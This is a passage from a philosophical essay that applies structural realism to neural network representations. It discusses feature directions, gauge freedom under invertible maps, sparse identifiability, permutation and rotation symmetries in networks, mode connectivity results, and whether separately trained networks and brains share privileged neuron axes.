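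| Input | Activations before | Activations after | Logit for "city", before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | (3, 4) | (−25, 4) | 5 |
| Rome | (4, 3) | (−17, 3) | 4.8 |
| banana | (−4, 3) | (−25, 3) | 0 |

Before the change, Paris was 1.4 from Rome and 7.1 from banana. Now it is 8.1 from Rome and 1 from banana. The outputs are identical, but linear CKA between the two versions is only 0.36.

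This freedom is even greater in high dimensions. If 1,000 inputs have linearly independent activations in a layer with 4,000 dimensions, a suitable invertible matrix A can map those activations to any other 1,000 linearly independent vectors. The network's outputs are therefore compatible with almost any set of pairwise distances among those inputs.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on two trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. Cain inserted an invertible matrix after the last hidden layer and its inverse into the classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours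 on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72 in both networks. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but it means that the lists shared about eight neighbours out of ten. Cain also suggests that CKA tends to be more stable under such maps, although it can still fall a long way, as in the example above.

These experiments show what is possible, but not what training tends to produce. Laakso and Cottrell found that small networks trained separately on the same inputs had very similar distances between their activations, so training may well favour some geometries over others. But this inference uses evidence about training as well as outputs. Someone who holds the epistemic view and has only the outputs can claim to know linear relations, but not distances.

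### If everything is open to inspection

One objection is that nothing in a network is hidden. Anyone with the model can print every weight and activation, and so can see whether Paris was at (3, 4) or (−25, 4). The two versions of the layer are different networks that behave alike, and a researcher who has one of them can tell which it is and can measure its distances as well as its outputs.

This defeats the argument in the case of A. The third premise was also weaker than it looked, because applying A to both the dictionary and the activations leaves every coefficient the same, as a rotation does. A changes the directions and the angles between them, but the catalogue still lists a "city" feature with the values 5, 4.8 and 0.

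A better argument for the epistemic view uses a different transformation, which leaves the network alone and changes only the description of it. If the activations are X = ZD, where each row of Z holds one input's coefficients, then for any invertible matrix B

X = ZD = (ZB⁻¹)(BD).

In the invented layer, Paris can be written as 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) and 0 of (−0.8, 0.6), or as 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1). Both pairs of directions reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, and X alone gives no reason to prefer either pair. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about autoencoders. If one solution has separate coordinates for speech and music, another that blends the two can reconstruct the data equally well.

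We can know every number in the network without knowing which directions its computation uses. The weights narrow this down more in some places than in others. At a softmax output, the logit for "city" given Paris is 5 whether we compute it as 5 × 1 + 0 × 0 using one pair of directions or as 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 using the other. The hardware multiplies neuron by neuron, but it would do that in any coordinates, so this is weak evidence that the neurons are the features. In the hidden part of an MLP block, by contrast, the neuron axes are privileged. If the nonlinear function there is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the only changes of axes that commute with it are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Here we can identify the units of computation from the weights, although a feature might still be a combination of several units.

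The second premise also needs a qualification. Realists have long replied to such arguments that scientists can choose between theories that fit the same observations, and dictionary learning does so by favoring sparse coefficients. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that such preferences can sometimes determine the right choice. In their setting, hidden variables generate the data, and a network learns to classify them. With enough dimensions, the best network recovers the variables up to a linear map, as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Two kinds of extra assumption then remove the linear mixing.

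In one case, the activations cannot be negative, there are as many neurons as variables, and the network is optimized to keep activations small for a given amount of variation. Each neuron in the best network then encodes exactly one variable, because rotating the axes would make some activations negative, and mixtures that stay positive need larger activations. In the other case, at most k variables are active at once, and the network's compression keeps all such combinations distinct. A search for the sparsest explanation then recovers the variables, even if they outnumber the neurons. In both cases, the variables are determined except for their order and scale.

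Simulations agreed with the theory. Every network with enough neurons recovered the variables up to a linear map, but individual neurons matched individual variables only when the data were sparse and the activations could not be negative. When the labels depended on eight dimensions and the layer had fewer than eight neurons, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones, so even linear identifiability fails in that case.

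These theorems refute the argument's conclusion if it means that nobody could ever know the right directions. But a researcher can be only as confident in the directions as in the theorems' assumptions. It is possible to check from the architecture whether activations can be negative, but much harder to check whether the world consists of sparse, separate variables. The theorems also assume that there is a definite list of variables to find, which a sceptic about feature catalogues may not accept.

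### Whether interventions help

Researchers can also change activations and observe the effects, which can rule out some directions that look convincing. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues of BERT, an early language model. Linear classifiers could identify both parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT's activations. Removing the part-of-speech information made BERT much worse at predicting words, but removing the phrase-boundary information had almost no effect. A classifier's accuracy at identifying a property therefore did not show how much BERT relied on it.

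A successful intervention is harder to interpret. In the original version of the invented layer, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the logit for "city" by 1, but so does adding (1, 0.5). A researcher who measured only that logit could not tell which was the city direction. Measuring other outputs would distinguish these two vectors, but would not settle how to divide the space into features. At the last layer, the effects of vectors on the logits add up. The effects of v and w therefore determine those of v + w and v − w, and vice versa, so either pair could be the features. Earlier in the network, where effects pass through nonlinear functions, interventions could provide more evidence. If v and w each had a steady effect whatever else was active, while the effect of v + w varied, we would have good reason to treat v and w as the features.

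Joshi and colleagues compare the researcher to someone with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Sometimes the right data can also reveal hidden differences. One variant of the sparse autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, and provably recovers those concepts up to order and scale if they vary in enough different combinations. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

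On this account our ignorance depends on the experiments available, and better experiments can reduce it. Poincaré's view is stricter, since he held that the real objects are ones that "Nature will hide forever from our eyes". For that view to apply to a network, there would have to be two sets of directions that no possible experiment on the network could tell apart. The last layer may be such a case, because vectors there affect the logits only by addition. But if even a complete account of what every vector does leaves the choice between the two sets open, it is hard to say what fact about the network we would still not know.

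## The ontic view: only relational structure exists

The ontic view implies that if no possible experiment could distinguish between two sets of feature directions, there is no fact about which set is right. Philosophers developed several versions of this view for physics, and each suggests a claim about features.

The view conflicts with a common picture of networks. Williams and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, has a core working assumption that features are a network's fundamental components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler factors. On this account, features are to a network roughly what cells are to an organism.

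"Ontic" has another use in this field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for "ontic" explanations, which consist of real, physical entities. An explanation that cites features could be ontic in that sense, but an ontic structural realist would be suspicious of it.

### What there is to deny

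An ontic structural realist has to accept that feature directions exist as vectors. The activation space of the invented layer contains (0.6, 0.8), which scored Paris and Rome as cities. It also contains (0.28, 0.96) and every other direction in the plane, and it would contain them even if the network had never been trained. Calling (0.6, 0.8) a feature direction adds the claim that the network uses it to represent something, and that it doesn't use (0.28, 0.96) this way. The ontic structural realist denies that any direction is a feature direction in its own right.

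This also avoids a puzzle that McKenzie (2017) raises about physics in *Ontic Structural Realism*. Structural realists tend to explain "object" by pointing to examples, such as particles, which makes it hard to see how they can then deny that objects exist. The difficulty doesn't arise for features, because we can point to a vector, agree that it exists, and deny that it meets the review's definition of a feature.

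### Versions of the view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven claims that ontic structural realists have made at one time or another. Some overlap, and four are useful here.

Eliminative structural realists hold that there are no individuals, only relational structure. Votsis (2012), in *How Not to Be a Realist*, calls the two readings of this claim the "no objects" and "no individuals" views. If there are no objects, the layer represents no features at all, and "city" is shorthand for facts such as Paris lying closer to Rome than to banana. If there are objects but no individuals, the layer may well represent something with the plane that (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) span, but there is no fact about how that plane divides into separate features. The founders of the view disagree about which reading they need. McKenzie notes that Ladyman requires only that the things related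 not be individuals, whereas Steven French replies that non-individuals can still be members of sets, so giving up individuality does not necessarily eliminate objects.

Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam hold that objects exist as well as relations. In their original "moderate" version, objects and relations depend on each other, and an object has no properties except its relations to other objects. The city feature would then exist, but a complete description of it would mention only relations, such as the inputs that activate it, its angles to other feature directions and its effects on the output. Esfeld and Lam (2010) revised this position in *Ontic structural realism as a metaphysics of objects*. They now think that the distinction between objects and relations belongs to our thought and language, and that relations are the ways in which objects exist. They also allow intrinsic properties,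 as long as these do not determine which object is which. The length of a row in an SAE dictionary is analogous. Each row has a length of one whatever the other rows are like, but because all the rows share this property, it doesn't distinguish the city direction from any other.

In another version of this view, features may exist, but one is the city feature and another the fruit feature only because of their places in a pattern of relations. A direction considered alone would be neither. Esfeld (2025), in *Primitive ontology, structural realism and the laws of nature*, gives an exact requirement of this kind for a world of featureless point particles related only by distance. Any two distinct particles must have different lists of distances to the other particles. Paris, Rome and banana meet this requirement, since Paris has distances of 1.4 and 7.1, Rome has 1.4 and 8, and banana has 7.1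 and 8. The square of inputs A, B, C and D does not, because every corner is √2 from two of the others and 2 from the third.

Esfeld accepts that the view rules out symmetrical arrangements, even isosceles triangles, and replies that we have no need to allow for entirely symmetrical worlds. A researcher can't give this reply about neural networks, because anyone can build a layer whose responses form a square. In practice we tell the corners apart by the inputs that produced them, but those labels are not part of the distances.

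Finally, objects may be constructs. In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross describe them as practical devices that agents use to find their way around and to build approximate representations of the world. "City" would then be a convenient way to refer to a large number of relations. It would be true and useful to say that (0.6, 0.8) is active on Paris, but it would be the researcher who divided the space into "city" and other features. Culcu's "structural idealists" think that the structures are human constructs too, but Ladyman and Ross do not. Anyone who eliminates objects needs some account of this kind to explain why scientists find it so helpful to talk about them.

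### Do relations come first?

French doubts that the versions that keep objects are stable. He argues that if there is nothing to an object beyond its relations, it is no longer an object in any serious sense. McKenzie adds that if only what is fundamental is real, making relations more fundamental than objects amounts to eliminating the objects. So it matters a lot whether relations really are more fundamental. For feature directions, we can check part of this with arithmetic.

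In the invented layer, the city direction (0.6, 0.8) is one fifth of Paris's activation vector, (3, 4), so an input's city score is its dot product with Paris divided by 5. The scores are the same as before: 25/5 = 5 for Paris, 24/5 = 4.8 for Rome and 0 for banana. If we measure similarity by the dot product, scoring high on "city" in this layer is the same as being similar to Paris.

Something like this holds for any direction that is a weighted sum of activation vectors. If v = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, then

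v · xⱼ = a₁(x₁ · xⱼ) + … + aₙ(xₙ · xⱼ).

The terms in brackets are similarities between inputs, so anyone who has the weights and the table of similarities can compute every input's score without seeing the activations.

The calculation also works in reverse. On the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), Paris scores 5 and 0, and Rome scores 4.8 and −1.4. The distance between them is √(0.2² + 1.4²), or about 1.4. So a complete set of feature scores, together with the angles between the directions, determines the distances, just as the similarities determine the scores. Philosophers say that x supervenes on y if x cannot differ without a difference in y. McKenzie explains that y can be more fundamental than x only if x supervenes on y, but that supervenience alone does not make y more fundamental. Here the supervenience runs both ways, so it cannot establish which is more fundamental. If anything,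 this fits the moderate version better than the stronger ones.

The formula also works for (0.28, 0.96) or any other direction in the plane. It shows that scores are relational but gives no reason to call some directions features and not others. An eliminativist will say this is the right result.

### Relations without relata

The standard objection to eliminative structural realism is that relations need things to relate. Anjan Chakravartty wrote in 1998 that nobody can intelligibly believe in relations without also believing that some things are related. Esfeld and Lam separate this metaphysical objection from two others. One is that physics gives us no reason to abandon objects, even if it gives us reason to revise our idea of them. The other is that statements about structure in logic normally quantify over objects. In Votsis's definition, which is typical, a structure is a non-empty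 set of objects together with relations on that set, so without objects there is nothing to define the relations on.

Structural realists have replied in several ways:

- We can study a relation such as "larger than" without caring which things are larger than which. On this reply, what exists is the relation itself, understood as something abstract in the manner of Plato.
- Each thing that stands in a relation might turn out, on closer analysis, to be a structure of further relations, and so on without end. McKenzie thinks this is coherent but sees no empirical reason to believe it.
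- There are relata, but they are only the points where relations intersect.
- Category theory, a branch of mathematics that emphasises the mappings between structures, might describe a structure without starting from a set of objects. Esfeld and Lam doubt that it is free of set theory and so do not think it a workable alternative.

Esfeld and Lam also raise the objection against people who keep objects but derive them from relations. If the relations come first, they must at some stage have had no relata. Esfeld and Lam's own version avoids the problem because its relations never exist without objects.

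How much of this applies to networks depends on what the relata are. Each row and column of a distance table has the name of an input, such as "Paris", but a distance holds between two activation vectors and relates the inputs only through the network's responses to them. Neither the inputs nor the activation vectors are features, and the table has no row for a feature such as "city". Someone who believes in the distances but not in features is therefore not committed to relations without relata, because the distances still relate inputs and activations.

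Features appear as relata when researchers compare the directions in a dictionary. For instance, the cosine between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.96. An eliminativist about features can accept this result, because the cosine holds between two vectors and the eliminativist doesn't deny that the vectors exist.

The ontic thesis about networks is therefore much weaker than the one about physics. Radical structural realists about physics want to do without objects at the most basic level, whereas those about features remove one layer of description and keep everything below it, including the activations, the weights and the computer. Someone who says that constellations are only ways of grouping stars still believes in the stars, and in the same way this view still has things for the relations to hold between.

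The weaker thesis is easier to defend, but it also loses some of its support. In quantum physics, entangled particles stand in relations that the particles' own properties do not determine, which is a reason to regard those relations as basic. Distances between activations are more like the relation "heavier than". Esfeld and Lam point out that if mass is an intrinsic property, then facts about what is heavier than what follow from the masses. In the same way, the activations (3, 4) for Paris and (4, 3) for Rome determine the distance between them. So even if relations are prior to features, they are not prior to activations. Analysing the activations themselves into relations does not help, because the analysis soon reaches numbers in a computer's memory, and anything beyond that is a question about physics.

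Another of Chakravartty's objections applies better to networks. In nature, some properties regularly occur together, such as negative charge and a particular mass. Chakravartty asks whether this is a coincidence or whether there is an object, such as an electron, that has both. French answers that objects are nothing more than such coincidences. Something similar happens in networks wherever the linear representation hypothesis holds, because the same direction can be used both to measure a feature and to steer behaviour. A single "city" unit in the network would explain why the two go together.

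An eliminativist can easily explain the last layer, where a single output vector determines both the logit for "city" and the most efficient way to raise it. In earlier layers, the explanation must include how later parts of the network use a direction, and the distances among a layer's activations do not contain that information. This is a serious problem for the view that the structure consists only of distances.

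### A brain area, a network and a set of points

Bas van Fraassen has argued that radical structural realism erases the distinction between physical structure and the abstract structure that mathematicians study. The same structure can exist in the physical world or only on paper, so the difference between the two cases is not structural. If only structure exists, it seems that nothing could make that difference. He also thinks that the word "structure" loses its meaning on this view, because "if there is no non-structure, there is no structure either".

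To see whether the charge applies to networks, suppose a researcher shows 1,000 pictures to a monkey and to a network, and finds exactly the same table of distances in a patch of the monkey's visual cortex and in one layer of the network. A mathematician then defines 1,000 points with the same distances. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair off their members so that corresponding relations hold in both. The patch, the layer and the set of points are all isomorphic, so in Votsis's terms they share an abstract structure.

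Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, reserves "concrete structure" for relations between properties of things in the natural world. Two concrete structures are the same only if their elements and relations are of the same kinds. Differences between the firing rates of cells and differences between numbers in a chip are of different kinds. The brain area and the network therefore have different concrete structures, and the mathematician's points have none.

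This reply is hard to combine with the most radical view of physics, which leaves no kinds of elements to appeal to. Defenders of that view disagree about what to say instead. Simon Saunders replies that the world's structure need not be mathematical just because mathematics describes it. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that it is mathematical. Ladyman and Ross hold that nobody can explain what makes the world's structure physical.

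Someone who eliminates only features can use Chakravartty's distinction, because the cells and the chips still exist on this view. The charge is a problem only for those who say that a representation is nothing more than its distance table. They would have to conclude that the mathematician's points represent the pictures as well as the monkey's brain does, which is absurd, since nothing about the points depends on any picture.

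A better account would include what structural realists call modal structure, the facts about what could or must happen. The 1,000 points don't determine how the network would respond to a new picture, or whether its output would change if we changed an activation. Modal structure might also distinguish the brain from the network, since two systems that agree on 1,000 pictures can disagree on the next one or break down differently when damaged. If they never differed in any such way, it would be reasonable to say that they represent the pictures alike and differ only in what they are made of.

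### Features as real patterns

An ontic structural realist can also accommodate features. Ladyman and Ross accommodate the objects of sciences other than fundamental physics by adopting Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. The philosopher James McAllister explains that Dennett wanted to separate patterns that correspond to structures in the world from spurious ones, and proposed economy of description and projectability as the criteria. A pattern is projectable if it supports predictions about cases we have not yet examined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a wave on a beach. A wave is short-lived and has fuzzy edges, but a surfer or lifeguard who ignored waves and tried to track the water molecules would predict very little.

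Constellations generally fail this test. The bright stars of Orion lie at very different distances from us, and we can infer little about a star from knowing that it belongs to Orion, except where to look for it. The Pleiades are a real pattern, because gravity holds the cluster together and its stars travel through space as a group.

A feature can meet both criteria. For example, a layer might have 4,000 neurons and its SAE 32,000 dictionary entries, of which 50 are active on each input. Listing the active entries and their amounts replaces 4,000 activations with 100 numbers. The dictionary itself contains 128 million numbers, so the SAE description becomes shorter overall only after about 33,000 inputs. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, since the SAE's reconstructions are only approximate. For projectability, a "city" feature should be active on the names of cities that were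 not in the SAE's training data, and it should help to predict what the model does with them. It should also improve these predictions beyond what the other features provide, because Ladyman and Ross count only patterns that play a non-redundant part in projectable regularities. They and other philosophers have repeatedly revised Dennett's definition, and not everyone accepts that compression is the right measure.

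*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on an earlier article, applies the idea to language models, defending the view that linguistic structure is a real pattern in both human minds and neural networks. Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman had wondered whether this gets the idea backwards, since discussions of real patterns often use the Game of Life, where complex patterns emerge from simple rules that switch the cells of a grid on and off. The paper responds that other standard examples, such as beliefs and desires, rest on something extremely complicated. This seems right, and a simpler description is more valuable when the lower level is complicated. Raphaël Millière, another commentator, thought the original article had understated what mechanistic interpretability could reveal about how models solve linguistic tasks. The paper is also enthusiastic about this research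 but expresses more doubt that the results will show cleanly which algorithms are the real ones. The same doubt applies to features, because a researcher has to interpret a feature before testing what it predicts.

Ladyman and Ross use real patterns as a criterion of existence, so a "city" feature that met this criterion would exist in the same sense as a wave. Accepting features as real patterns is therefore incompatible with the "no objects" version of the ontic view. It is also hard to reconcile with calling features mere devices, unless that means only that people choose which real patterns to pay attention to.

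Such a person can still reject the review's definition of features as units that nobody can disentangle further. Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists depends on scale, so a pattern can be real at one scale and absent at another. "City" might be the best way to predict how a model handles addresses, while "Paris" and "Rome" are better for predicting its answers about museums. Both the smaller and the larger dictionary would then describe real features, and neither set would be fundamental. But a researcher who never thought features were fundamental could agree with all this and see no need to call it structural realism.

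A stricter test may be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that structural realists could require different methods of detection to agree before they count a pattern as an object, though it leaves this idea for further work. For a direction in a network, two such methods are classifying inputs and intervening on activations. If both identified the same "city" direction, and nearby directions did worse on both, an eliminativist would have to explain why that direction was special without calling it a feature.

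## Interchangeable neurons and the argument from indistinguishable particles

A common argument for the ontic view in physics concerns indistinguishable particles. Neural networks seem to offer a parallel, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If interchangeable particles are not individuals, perhaps interchangeable neurons aren't either. This matters for features because the neuron axes are the most obvious candidates for directions that belong to the network itself and not just to an observer's description of it.

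### Particles that nothing distinguishes

All electrons have the same mass and charge, and two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom also have the same spatial state. Quantum theory describes their spins by a "singlet state", in which the spins are opposite along any measured direction, but neither electron has a definite spin. The theory attributes all the same properties to both electrons. This seems to violate the principle of the identity of indiscernibles, according to which no two things have all their properties in common.

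In 1988 Steven French and Michael Redhead presented the problem as a dilemma. Either quantum particles are not individuals, or something that no experiment can detect makes each one the particular particle it is. Philosophers call this something a haecceity, or "thisness".

The way physicists count arrangements of particles suggests, but doesn't prove, that some particles are not individuals. Suppose particles 1 and 2 can each be in state a or state b. If the particles are distinct, there are four arrangements: both in a, both in b, 1 in a with 2 in b, and 1 in b with 2 in a. If all four are equally likely, the particles will be in different states half of the time. Bosons, such as photons, behave as if the last two arrangements were one, leaving three equally likely arrangements, so they are in different states only a third of the time. (Electrons are fermions, which never share a state,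 so for them only one arrangement is left.) Swapping two bosons therefore does not seem to produce a new situation. But the count would be the same if bosons were individuals and the laws of nature prevented the pair from entering an unsymmetrical state.

Ontic structural realists respond by dropping the individuals and keeping the relations, such as the opposite spins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections. Chakravartty argues that the same choice arises for everyday objects, so it can't be a special reason to give up particles. Matteo Morganti points out that in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, the particles may be distinguishable by location. But quantum field theory helps the structural realist, because it treats particles as excitations of a field, which are hard to regard as individuals.

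Simon Saunders rejects the dilemma. He calls two things weakly discernible if some relation holds between them that neither bears to itself. Each electron in the singlet state has the opposite spin to the other, and no electron has the opposite spin to itself, so there must be two of them. We still can't say which is which, but we don't need a haecceity to explain why there are two. The square of inputs A, B, C and D, which Esfeld's requirement excludes, has four distinct corners by Saunders's standard, since each is √2 from its neighbours and 0 from itself.

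Many philosophers find this circular, because a relation can hold between two things only if there are already two things. Saunders, Ladyman and Ross think the reverse, that facts about how many electrons there are hold only because of the relations between them.

### Relabelling hidden units

Let x be a column of inputs to a layer with m hidden units. W₁ holds the incoming weights, with one row per unit, and W₂ holds the outgoing weights, with one column per unit. A nonlinear function σ acts on each unit separately, so the output is W₂σ(W₁x).

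To reorder the units, multiply W₁ on the left by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Then multiply W₂ on the right by the transpose, Pᵀ. Because σ treats every unit alike, we can reorder before or after applying it, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The transpose of a permutation matrix undoes the reordering, so PᵀP is the identity. Therefore

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

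Biases, if there are any, move with their units. There are m! ways to order m units. A layer with 3 hidden units has 6 versions that compute the same function, and for a layer with 2,048 units the number of versions has 5,895 digits.

The order of the units matters when researchers combine networks. Suppose a network has one input and two ReLU units, with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. It computes the absolute value of its input, since one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A network with incoming weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function. But if we average the two networks' weights, both incoming weights become 0, and so does every output. If we swap the second network's units first, its weights match the first network's, and averaging leaves them unchanged.

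For larger networks, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to another and record the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss along this line exceeds a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the two ends. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barriers between independently trained networks are due to the order of the neurons, and that with suitable permutations the networks all lie in one low-loss region. The following year, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding such permutations, and reduced the barrier to zero for some image classifiers. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general. But according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), low-loss straight paths typically don't exist between the raw weights but often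 appear once researchers take a model's symmetries into account.

Permutations are not enough to align transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from different random starting points and measured the loss barriers between them. The image classifiers learned from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the language models learned from books.

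| Alignment before averaging | Barrier, image classifiers | Barrier, language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned permutations only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned permutations and rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering therefore accounts for most of the barrier in both cases, and rotations of the residual stream account for much of the rest. This is good evidence that much of the apparent difference between trained networks comes only from how we write them down.

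However, a low barrier doesn't prove that the matched units have the same function. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two original models' computations run almost independently. If this independence is why averaging works, a permutation may succeed by keeping the models from interfering with each other, even if it doesn't pair similar units.

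### What changes when neurons trade places

Trained neurons are usually much easier to tell apart than electrons. In the absolute-value network, one unit responds only to positive inputs and the other only to negative ones. A permutation moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, so each unit still responds to the same inputs and only its position in the list changes. French and Redhead's dilemma does not arise here, because the units differ in ordinary measurable properties.

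Hidden units don't follow boson statistics either. Suppose a program sets the incoming weights of two units independently to 1 or −1, with equal probability. The units will differ half of the time, as distinct objects should, whereas bosons would differ a third of the time. The computer stores each unit's weights at a definite place in memory, so there are four possible arrangements even though two of them compute the same function.

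A closer parallel comes from general relativity, which describes spacetime as a collection of points with geometrical properties. Given one solution to the theory's equations, we can smoothly reassign these properties to different points and get another solution that no observation could distinguish from the original. In 1987 John Earman and John Norton used this fact in what philosophers call the hole argument. We can limit the reassignment to one region, the hole, so that the two solutions match everywhere outside it. If the solutions describe different possible worlds, then everything outside the hole, including the entire past, does not determine what happens inside it. Earman and Norton thought that physics, rather than a philosophical belief in spacetime points, should settle whether the world is deterministic.

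A hidden layer is like the hole in the hole argument. If we hold fixed the inputs, the outputs and the rest of the network's behaviour, there are still m! ways to assign the weights of the layer's m units to positions in the layer. It is more natural to call these one representation written in different orders than m! different representations.

Oliver Pooley takes a similar view of spacetime. He accepts that the points exist but holds that their relations to each other determine which point is which. The equivalent view of a network is that hidden units exist and that their connections determine which unit is which. This is a kind of structuralism, but it gives no reason to deny that neurons exist. Pooley also denies that spacetime points and quantum particles are closely analogous, because he thinks general relativity does not leave the status of its objects open in the way quantum mechanics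 does. So even if neurons are just like spacetime points, the argument about particles does not automatically apply to them.

The hardest case is a pair of units with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. They respond identically to every input, and swapping them leaves even the weight matrices unchanged. If two of three hidden units are duplicates, the 6 orderings give only 3 different sets of weights. Ordinary gradient descent never makes the two units differ, because it changes both by the same amount at every step.

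Duplicate units are still weakly discernible, because an experimenter can switch one off while the other stays on, and a single unit can't be both off and on at once. Switching off one removes half of their joint contribution to the output, and switching off both removes all of it. So there is a fact about how many units there are, although only their location distinguishes them.

We cannot determine the number of duplicate units from the network's outputs. Two duplicates that each have activation h and outgoing weights v together contribute 2vh, the same as a single unit with activation h and outgoing weights 2v. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) therefore ignore the number of copies of each axis in *Contravariance Theory*, a mathematical study of when networks must develop the same axes.

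But copies do affect representational geometry. In the original four-point layer, A and C are 2 apart, and so are B and D. If we replace neuron 1 with four copies, each with a quarter of its outgoing weights, the output stays the same. But A and C are now 4 apart, while B and D are still 2 apart, and CKA with the original layer is 0.86. As Yamins and Nayebi point out, unequal numbers of copies can make the distance tables of two networks arbitrarily different, even if the networks have the same set of axes. This is awkward for anyone who wants to eliminate neurons but keep the distances, because the distances depend on how many neurons there are.

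### Rotations and the neuron axes

CKA is invariant to both permutations and rotations, but they affect the neuron axes differently. Swapping two neurons exchanges the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer keeps the same pair of axes. A rotation by 45 degrees moves (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which is not a neuron axis.

Nonlinear functions that act on each neuron separately are sensitive to rotation. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A layer with rotated activations therefore computes a different function, and in general no change to the outgoing weights can restore the original one.

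This makes the neuron axes privileged, but it does not make them features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that features often fail to line up with a layer's privileged axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers a tool to test whether activations cluster around those axes after training.

Different parts of a transformer have different symmetries. Theus and colleagues identify several, each of which leaves the output unchanged as long as the neighbouring weights change to compensate:

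| Part of the transformer | Changes of axes that preserve the output |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden units of an MLP block | Reordering, and with a ReLU also positive rescaling |
| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection |
| Queries and keys inside an attention head, which determine where the head looks for information | Any invertible linear map |

The residual stream allows rotations because the only nonlinear operation on it is normalisation. A common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length and so is unchanged by rotation. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and an older form, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries. These steps depend on the choice of axes, but they are linear, so we can move them into the neighbouring weight matrices.

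Training could still favour particular axes in the residual stream. Adam, the most common optimisation method, scales each weight's update separately, so it would update a rotated network differently from the original. But in experiments by Theus and colleagues, which used Adam, the rotation that best matched two networks' weights looked largely arbitrary, so any such effect was not obvious.

### Whether separately trained networks share axes

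In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) compare two hypotheses about networks trained from different starting points. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, individual neurons respond similarly to inputs across networks. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks arrive at similar geometries, but their axes point in unrelated directions. CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances can't distinguish these hypotheses because rotations don't change their values.

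If two layers have the same number of neurons, we can look for the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest average correlation between paired neurons. Soft matching extends this to layers of different sizes by letting each neuron divide its match among several partners. The score is

s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of the two activation matrices and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match between them. No share can be negative. If the layers have M and N neurons, each neuron in the first has a total share of 1/M and each neuron in the second has a total share of 1/N. The soft matching distance uses the same shares but minimises the squared distances between columns.

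These constraints prevent a large layer from scoring as similar to every other layer. Suppose X and Y have three neurons each, with nothing in common between the two layers, and Z has copies of all six. If each neuron in X and Y were matched to its best partner in Z, both layers would match Z perfectly despite not matching each other. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations and measured how the score changed. If the arbitrary basis hypothesis is right, the score should stay the same. For two image classifiers trained from different random weights, it fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell for networks with different architectures and for networks trained on different sets of pictures. The axes were far from identical, but they agreed more than chance would predict.

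Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. They also found that the privileged axes allowed for fewer active neurons and less wiring.

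Brain scans provide less direct evidence than networks do. Khosla and Williams used fMRI for their own comparison with the brain. Each fMRI measurement comes from a voxel, a small block of tissue containing a very large number of neurons. Agreement between voxels and artificial neurons is therefore not agreement between individual neurons, and it may partly reflect how the brain groups similar cells together. The agreement would still be hard to explain if axes meant nothing.

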